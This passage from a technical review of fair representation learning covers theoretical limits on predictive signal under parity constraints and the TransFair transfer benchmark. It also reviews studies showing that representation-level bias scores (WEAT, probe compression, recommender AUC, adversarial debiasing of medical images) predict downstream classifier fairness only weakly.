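Approximate fairness leaves room for some signal. For a single classifier, let TPR and FPR be its true-positive and false-positive rates, and measure its predictive signal in a group by |TPR − FPR|. Random guessing has a signal of 0 and perfect prediction a signal of 1. The difference between the groups' approval rates splits into three parts:

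r₀ − r₁ = b₀ (TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − b₀) (FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (b₀ − b₁) (TPR₁ − FPR₁).

Let ε be the parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The first two parts together are at most ρ in size, so

signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / |b₀ − b₁|.

By symmetry, the limit applies to the signal in either group. Smola and Smola prove the limit for whole representations, using maximum mean discrepancy in place of the three gaps. The same steps prove it with total variation distance.

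Both banks in the first section reach this limit exactly. The bank with true-positive rates of 0.8 and false-positive rates of 0.2 has ε = 0.12 and ρ = 0, so its signal can be at most 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, and its actual signal is 0.6. After it closes the parity gap, its true-positive rates are 0.7 and 0.8 and its false-positive rates are 0.2 and 0.3. This gives ε = 0 and ρ = 0.1, and the signal is 0.5 in both groups. Closing the gap replaced one kind of unfairness with another and reduced accuracy.

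Smola and Smola's theorem rules out a useful representation that exactly satisfies both parity and equal true-positive and false-positive rates on any task where base rates differ. They conclude that it "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed", but most work on fair representations aims only at parity, which alone doesn't force the signal to zero. The bank with perfect foresight that approves 50 people from each group has a parity gap of zero and a signal of 0.83, though its true-positive and false-positive rates each differ by 0.17 between the groups. The certificates of FARE and others limit only the parity gap, so the theorem doesn't refute them.

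The producer can also reach the limit for moderate amounts of signal. It starts from a representation with equal error rates and replaces a random share of people's records with the same blank record. Every difference between groups and between labels then shrinks by the same factor. For example, if the first bank refused a random half of the people it would have approved, its parity gap would fall from 0.12 to 0.06 and its signal from 0.6 to 0.3.

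The paper's title refers to a more general theorem about checklists of criteria, each of which compares the groups' averages of some function, such as an approval rate. If the groups' data differ, satisfying a finite checklist, however long, does not rule out violating some other criterion. But for a representation with k values, k − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to determine whether the groups' distributions are equal. In the three-value example, if each of the first two values is as common in one group as in the other, the third must be too.

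### Tests on three datasets

Smola and Smola tested their results on Adult with sex as the protected attribute, on COMPAS with Black and white defendants, and on Californian incomes with white and non-white respondents. They first counted how many well-chosen comparisons of the original data were needed to account for 90% of the squared maximum mean discrepancy between the groups. They needed 12 on Adult, 2 on COMPAS and 30 on the Californian data.

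They then trained adversarial, noisy and prototype encoders with various fairness weights, and fitted a logistic regression to each representation. Every classifier stayed below the limit on signal. As the paper acknowledges, this isn't evidence for the theorem, because the limit follows from algebra and holds for any set of records. Most were well below the limit, so they were more unfair than their signal required.

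To test whether a practical rule could reach the limit, they used a linear program to pick approval thresholds at random, with different probabilities for each group. The table is for the rule with the most signal among those with equal error rates. Its signal always matched the best any threshold could achieve in the harder-to-predict group. The minimum unfairness is the base-rate gap multiplied by this signal.

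| Dataset | Base-rate gap | Signal with equal error rates | Best signal in the easier group | Minimum unfairness | Unfairness on new people, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.199 | 0.633 | 0.730 | 0.126 | 1.09 times |
| COMPAS | 0.132 | 0.306 | 0.369 | 0.040 | 1.87 times |
| Californian incomes | 0.086 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.055 | 1.005 times |

The rules came close to the minimum unfairness on Adult and the Californian data. The COMPAS result is inconclusive because the dataset has only 5,278 people and a rule with about 2.4 times the minimum would also have passed the test.

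Applying these rules requires knowing each person's group at decision time. A consumer who receives only Z doesn't know the group, so the producer would have to apply the rule and release its output as the representation. That output would serve only the task whose labels the producer had.

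## Do representation scores predict the fairness of real classifiers?

Most data consumers want accurate predictions and don't search for the most unfair classifier they could build. A data producer choosing between two representations therefore also wants to know which will produce fairer classifiers in ordinary use. Researchers have often assumed that it is the one with the better fairness score. Experiments on health records, text, film recommendations and medical images give this assumption limited support.

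### How testing on one task rewards a one-bit representation

Part of the problem is how researchers compare methods. They usually train the encoder with the label of one proxy task, train a classifier on Z for the same task, and report its accuracy and parity gap. Pouget and colleagues point out that a producer could then replace Z with the classifier's answer, a single bit per person. The accuracy and parity gap would stay the same, even though the bit contains nothing else about the person.

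The one-bit version can even get a better fairness score. Only four classifiers can be built on one bit: approve everyone, approve nobody, approve those with a 1, or approve those with a 0. The worst possible gap therefore equals the proxy classifier's gap, which the producer can estimate accurately from a modest sample. In the three-value example, suppose the proxy classifier accepts only the middle value. Merging the first and third values lowers the worst gap from 0.30 to 0 and leaves the proxy results unchanged. But a consumer can no longer do a task that depends on telling the first value from the third.

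Many prominent methods also train without a reconstruction loss, so the encoder has no reason to keep anything that the proxy task doesn't need.

### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues built TransFair, a benchmark that tests representations on tasks the encoder was not trained on. They set four criteria for the data.

- **Size and number of tasks.** There are enough records to train and test modern models, and at least one transfer task is largely unrelated to the proxy task.
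- **A relevant protected attribute.** On every task, a classifier trained on the raw data has a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5. With a smaller gap there is little to correct, and with a larger one fairness may be impossible at any useful accuracy.
- **Varied similarity to the proxy task.** They measure similarity by the share of people who have the same label in both tasks, and treat 50% as unrelated.
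- **Moderate difficulty.** A classifier trained on the raw data is right 70% to 90% of the time, and at least five percentage points more often than one that always gives the more common answer.

The similarity measure is rough, because 50% agreement means two tasks are unrelated only if one of them has equally many positive and negative labels. If two independent tasks each had 70% negative labels, their labels would match for 58% of people.

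The first dataset covers 183,896 working Californians, with sex as the protected attribute. The second is Heritage Health, with 218,415 records and patients split at age 60. The last three columns of the table describe classifiers that use the raw data or no data.

| Task | Same label as proxy task | Parity gap, raw data | Accuracy, raw data | Always the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% | 64.2% |
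| Earnings above $70,000 | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| Commute above 20 minutes | 59.3% | 0.066 | 72.7% | 59.5% |
| Worked at least 50 weeks | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% | 73.0% |
| Charlson index above zero (proxy) | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| METAB3 | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% | 65.1% |
| NEUMENT | 63.3% | 0.242 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| ARTHSPIN | 61.9% | 0.174 | 79.4% | 67.9% |
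| MSC2A3 | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% | 61.9% |

The comparison covered FARE, FCRL, the fair normalizing flows, the sigmoid metric and the compression method of Moyer and colleagues. Each method was used to train encoders on the proxy label with many settings. A small neural network then learned each task from the finished representations and was scored over five runs, as in the FCRL experiments.

All five methods did reasonably well on the tasks most similar to the proxy task, such as high earnings and METAB3. They did much worse on weeks worked and MSC2A3. On weakly related Heritage Health tasks, some of the representations meant to be fair led to larger parity gaps than the raw records did, the opposite of what someone would have expected from the proxy task alone.

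The ranking of the methods changed too. FARE seemed best overall on the proxy tasks, but the sigmoid metric matched or slightly beat it on other tasks, such as commuting time. Replacing the proxy loss with a reconstruction loss helped the sigmoid metric and Moyer's method a little on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but their representations were still of little use for MSC2A3. FARE gained more from a similar change but lost its certificate. These results come from two datasets, one fairness criterion and one kind of small network, so other consumers' models might give a different ranking.

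### How a fairer representation can produce a less fair classifier

It may seem odd that removing information about age could make decisions depend on age more. An invented example shows how it can happen. Each patient's record has three yes/no columns. The first, A, is a coin toss that has nothing to do with age. The second, B, is "yes" for 60% of older patients and 40% of younger ones. The third gives the patient's age group. A new task is to predict a condition that depends mainly on A and slightly on B:

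| A | B | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Yes | No | 80% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| No | No | 0% |

With the raw records, the most accurate classifier predicts the condition whenever A is "yes". It is right 90% of the time, and its parity gap is zero because A is unrelated to age. It ignores the age column, which adds nothing once A and B are known.

Now suppose the proxy task was to predict B, and the encoder kept only B. The worst possible gap falls from 1 to 0.2, since nobody can read the age group directly any more. But the consumer no longer has A, so the most accurate classifier predicts the condition from B. The condition affects 60% of patients with B and 40% of those without it, so this classifier is right only 60% of the time. Its parity gap is 0.2. The representation is safer against a consumer who wants to discriminate, but it makes an honest consumer's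 classifier less fair.

Something similar may have happened on Heritage Health. The Charlson index depends strongly on age, and an encoder trained to predict it may drop details that would have helped a classifier predict an unrelated condition more evenly across age groups. Pouget and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Association tests for word embeddings

Language-processing researchers had found a mismatch between scores and applications some years earlier. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that usually appear near it, so that words with related meanings get similar lists. Developers download embeddings and build many applications on them, much as data consumers build classifiers on a released representation.

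Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They adapted it from a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair concepts. One version compares male and female first names, and uses lists of career words and family words. Each name w gets the score

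s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over career words a − average of cos(w, b) over family words b,

where the cosine is close to 1 for words whose lists of numbers point the same way. The effect size is

(average s of male names − average s of female names) / (standard deviation of s over all the names).

In a standard embedding trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the web, this effect size was 1.81 out of a possible 2. To check that chance could not explain the difference, it was compared with the differences between random divisions of the names into two halves. Across 50 occupations, the correlation between an occupation's association with female words in the embedding and its actual share of women was 0.90.

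The effect size measures how consistently the two lists differ, but it is a poor measure of how large the difference is. It is 2 if every male name scores 0.1 and every female name −0.1, and still 2 if the scores are 0.001 and −0.001, a difference that would barely affect an application. A theorem connects the total variation distance to a parity gap, but no theorem does this for the effect size.

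Researchers nevertheless began using the test to judge whether they had removed bias from an embedding. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 papers from major conferences since January 2020 that used the test or its sentence version. They found no earlier research confirming that a better score meant less bias in applications.

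To test this, they trained embeddings with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText. They made the embeddings more or less biased by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, or by moving words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding. They then built applications on hundreds of these embeddings and compared each application's bias with the association score.

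One application was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the test sentences, a "he" or "she" refers to a person with a stereotypically male or female job, and the measure of bias is how much better the system does when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and the measure was the difference in precision or recall between tweets aimed at different groups. (Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the system flags.)

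No correlation between representation scores and bias in the application held across all conditions. In coreference, word2vec's scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias, and fastText's had none. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. The correlation with recall was positive for embeddings altered after training and negative for those altered through the training text, and the two cancelled out. Gender bias in Spanish showed no positive correlation under any condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should measure bias in the application itself.

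Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that many of these comparisons had paired different biases. For example, a test of whether male words lie closer to mathematics than to the arts doesn't measure whether a system expects physicians to be men. They repeated the analysis with word lists taken from each application's own test data. The correlation was then moderate to high for some measures of application bias but still weak or absent for others, so the mismatch explained only part of the earlier lack of correlation. A producer also can't match the word lists to an application that nobody has thought of yet.

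*The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender bias in a language model's input embeddings changed bias in a later task. Such a causal effect is compatible with a weak correlation between embedding bias and application bias, because an application's training data and design also affect its bias.

### Extracting gender with a probe

A probe can use everything in the representation, rather than the few dozen chosen words used in an association test, and is closer to the measures with proven bounds. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) compared the two approaches in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on coreference and on predicting people's occupations from short biographies, using the original training data and several versions altered to reduce gender bias.

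The probe learns to predict gender from growing portions of the data. The score, called compression, is higher when the probe needs fewer examples and makes fewer mistakes. It therefore measures how easily a probe can extract gender, not only whether it eventually succeeds.

In coreference, compression explained 82% of the variation in the main measure of application bias, and an association test adapted to modern language models explained 25%. For occupations, neither explained much at first. Compression explained 5% of the variation in the gaps between men's and women's true-positive rates, summed over all professions.

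Orgad and colleagues then froze the language models and trained new classifiers on them with the original, unbalanced data, as a data consumer might. The share explained by compression rose from 5% to 45%, while the association test still explained only 4%. In coreference, compression still explained 71% and the association test less than 1%.

The next table shows why retraining mattered for occupations. It measures bias as the correlation, across professions, between a profession's gap in true-positive rates and its share of women. Subsampling drops biographies, and oversampling repeats some, until each profession has equal numbers of men and women.

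| Training data for the language model | Compression | Bias, original classifier | Bias, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling seemed to remove more than half of the bias, but most of it returned when the classifier was replaced. The first classifier had learned to make fairer decisions from a representation in which gender was still easy to detect. Training only a classifier on balanced data, with RoBERTa left unchanged, also reduced bias sharply. The compression score partly predicted that the bias would return.

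Compression was still an imperfect guide. Removing gendered words gave less than half the compression of subsampling, yet the retrained classifiers were almost equally biased. The share of variation in false-positive-rate gaps that compression explained also fell from 35% to 5% after retraining. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, but the correlations for occupations are based on only four ways of preparing the training data.

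The result also depends on which texts the probe uses. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), Orgad and Belinkov kept the occupation classifiers but measured compression on the coreference sentences. Compression then explained about 2.5% of the variation in one bias measure, down from 57%. A producer who doesn't know the consumer's texts faces the same difficulty as one who must choose word lists.

Measurements of bias in real decisions also depend on the data. Orgad and Belinkov tested one occupation model on the original biographies and on a balanced version with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The correlation between the gap in precision and the share of women was 0.71 on the original data and −0.89 on the balanced data. Part of the disagreement between representation scores and classifier fairness may therefore come from the measures of classifier bias.

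Word2vec, fastText and RoBERTa are old, so these correlations may not hold for current embedding models. Newer work still gives reason for caution. Besides the conclusion in its title, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that different tests of a model's internal associations can disagree, and that a better score can leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

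### Film recommendations

A recommender system shows each user a ranked list, so a parity gap in yes-or-no decisions doesn't directly apply. *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations* (Vassøy, Kille and Langseth, 2026) compared how well a predictor could identify a user's group from the system's internal representation and from the 40 items the system recommended. It scored both by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

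The experiments used ratings from about 6,000 users of the film site MovieLens, with gender and age as protected attributes. They also used artificial datasets in which the two groups' tastes ranged from separate to identical. The baseline was an ordinary recommender. Three others were designed to hide the user's group. Two of these changed the user's list of liked films before encoding it, and the third used adversarial training to filter the representation.

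Predicting a user's group from a list of recommended films is hard because most films appear on few lists. Vassøy and colleagues tried a neural network and a simpler rule, which calculates the share of each film's audience that belongs to the smaller group and takes the median over the 40 recommended films. A high median suggests that the user belongs to that group.

Hiding the group in the representation made the recommendations more alike across groups. But on MovieLens, the AUC for predicting the group from the recommendations approached 0.5 when the AUC for predicting it from the representation was still about 0.6. Reducing the representation's AUC further would probably have made the recommendations less relevant without making them fairer.

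The representation score also failed to rank the methods. Recommenders with the same score could differ considerably in how much their lists revealed, and the difference between methods varied across datasets. On artificial data with fairly similar tastes, one of the methods that edit the user's list had a representation AUC about 0.04 worse than the adversarial method's, but its recommendations revealed about as much. On MovieLens, where tastes differ more, the relation was reversed.

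One reason for the mismatch is that a system can encode a user's group in differences too small to change the order of the films. Another is that the predictors may have missed group differences in the lists. The neural network often failed to learn even the simple audience rule when the groups had similar tastes, and differences could also appear below the fortieth place.

Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the representation score is at best an upper limit on how much a user's group can influence the recommendations. The proof of this limit assumes that decisions use only Z, but the systems they test also use viewing history, to leave out films the user has already seen. As a result, even a baseline that uses no representation and recommends the most popular films to everyone can produce lists that reveal something about gender. If a popular film appeals mainly to women, more women have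 seen it, so the baseline recommends it more often to men.

The study also suggests why some earlier papers reported perfect scores on MovieLens. Most of those papers tested users who had been in the training data, and a system can learn to hide which groups those particular users belong to. On new users, the best system that Vassøy and colleagues tested still had an AUC of about 0.6.

### Medical images and the causes of bias

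Hospitals usually care more about accurate diagnoses for every group than about equal rates of positive results. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that whether hiding a protected attribute can help with this aim depends on how the bias got into the data.

They divide an image into features that the disease causes, such as the pixels of a skin lesion, and features that the protected attribute causes, such as skin colour. They call a dataset unbiased if the second kind adds nothing to the prediction once the first kind is known. Three mechanisms can violate this condition.

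- **Presentation.** The disease looks different in different groups, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later.
- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group.
- **Annotation.** Doctors label the same disease differently in different groups.

None of these is necessarily unfair. If a disease really is more common in men, a model that uses sex makes better diagnoses. Jones and colleagues assume that the difference is a fault in the training data and ask whether a fair representation corrects it.

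One paper calls a fair representation effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if it keeps everything that helps to predict the label in the test data. It argues that a representation can't be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution. Ordinary training keeps group information only if it helps to predict the label in the training data. The same information then helps in the test data too, so a representation that removes it isn't harmless.

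This argument is right that removing information can't improve the best achievable accuracy on the same population, but the claim that an effective representation must lower accuracy is too strong. It relies on a lemma that a representation independent of the protected attribute can use only the disease features, but an encoder can also combine both kinds of feature so that the group differences cancel. The encoder in the earlier illustration of fair normalizing flows does this, hiding the group while keeping everything needed to predict the label. Ordinary training would have kept the information about the group. Zhao and Gordon's inequality implies that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups have different base rates and the records determine the label.

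Jones and colleagues tested their account on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They paired the datasets with sex, age, race or skin type as the protected attribute, making 11 combinations. They treated the original data as unbiased, then altered half the disease cases in one group by blurring the images (presentation), deleting the cases (prevalence) or labelling them healthy (annotation). They trained 660 models to compare ordinary training with two adversarial methods, and measured accuracy separately for each group.

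When training and test data were both unaltered, adversarial training never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and in some combinations lowered it considerably. When the training data were altered but the test data were not, adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group only if that group's images had been blurred and a network could easily identify the group from an image. It brought little or no benefit when cases had been deleted or mislabelled.

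The failure with deleted cases is notable because hiding the group ought to help there. Suppose half of each group has the disease, and the training data lack half of the cases in one group. Only a third of that group then appears ill, so a model that recognizes the group learns to diagnose its members too rarely. Hiding the group should prevent this, but the difference in prevalence also makes the signs of disease informative about the group, so an adversary pushes the encoder to remove those signs too.

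How easily a network could identify the group in the images was useful for predicting accuracy rather than fairness. In about 44 of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 combinations, the one with the more recognizable groups had the better accuracy result from adversarial training for the unaltered group. The same was true of about 43 pairs for the disadvantaged group. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, adversarial training made accuracy substantially worse for both. Jones and colleagues suggest that the signs of group and disease are more entangled in those images. They also used one set of training weights for all datasets, so a weaker adversary might have reduced accuracy less where the images revealed little about the group.

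Their blurred, deleted and mislabelled cases are simpler than real bias. A realistic test requires biased training data and unbiased test data for the same task, but they point out that anyone with the unbiased data could train on it instead.

### Ranking representations by an upper bound

These findings are consistent with the proofs, which limit only the largest parity gap a classifier on Z can have. If the limit is 0.30 for one representation and 0.10 for another, a bank's classifier could still have a gap of 0 on the first and 0.10 on the second. The limits show which representation is fairer for a task only if one representation's limit is below the gap that classifiers actually have on the other.

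A score is probably more informative for comparing fairness weights within a single method than for comparing different methods. For the ordinary recommender, the simple audience rule's AUC rose almost linearly with the representation AUC as the groups' tastes grew further apart. Different methods discard different information and may make group membership harder for one kind of classifier to predict than for another, so representations with the same score can lead to different decisions.

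A certificate guarantees that an honest consumer will be fairer with Z than with the raw data only if it is lower than the gap the consumer would have had with the raw data. For the Californian tasks in TransFair, this requires a certificate below about 0.05 to 0.07. On the four Heritage Health conditions in TransFair, the raw-data gaps range from 0.174 to 0.394. FARE's earlier test on the same conditions produced eight certificates, and only the three at 0.12 were below the corresponding gap. With the other five, which ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, a producer could not rule out that an honest consumer would have been fairer with the raw data.
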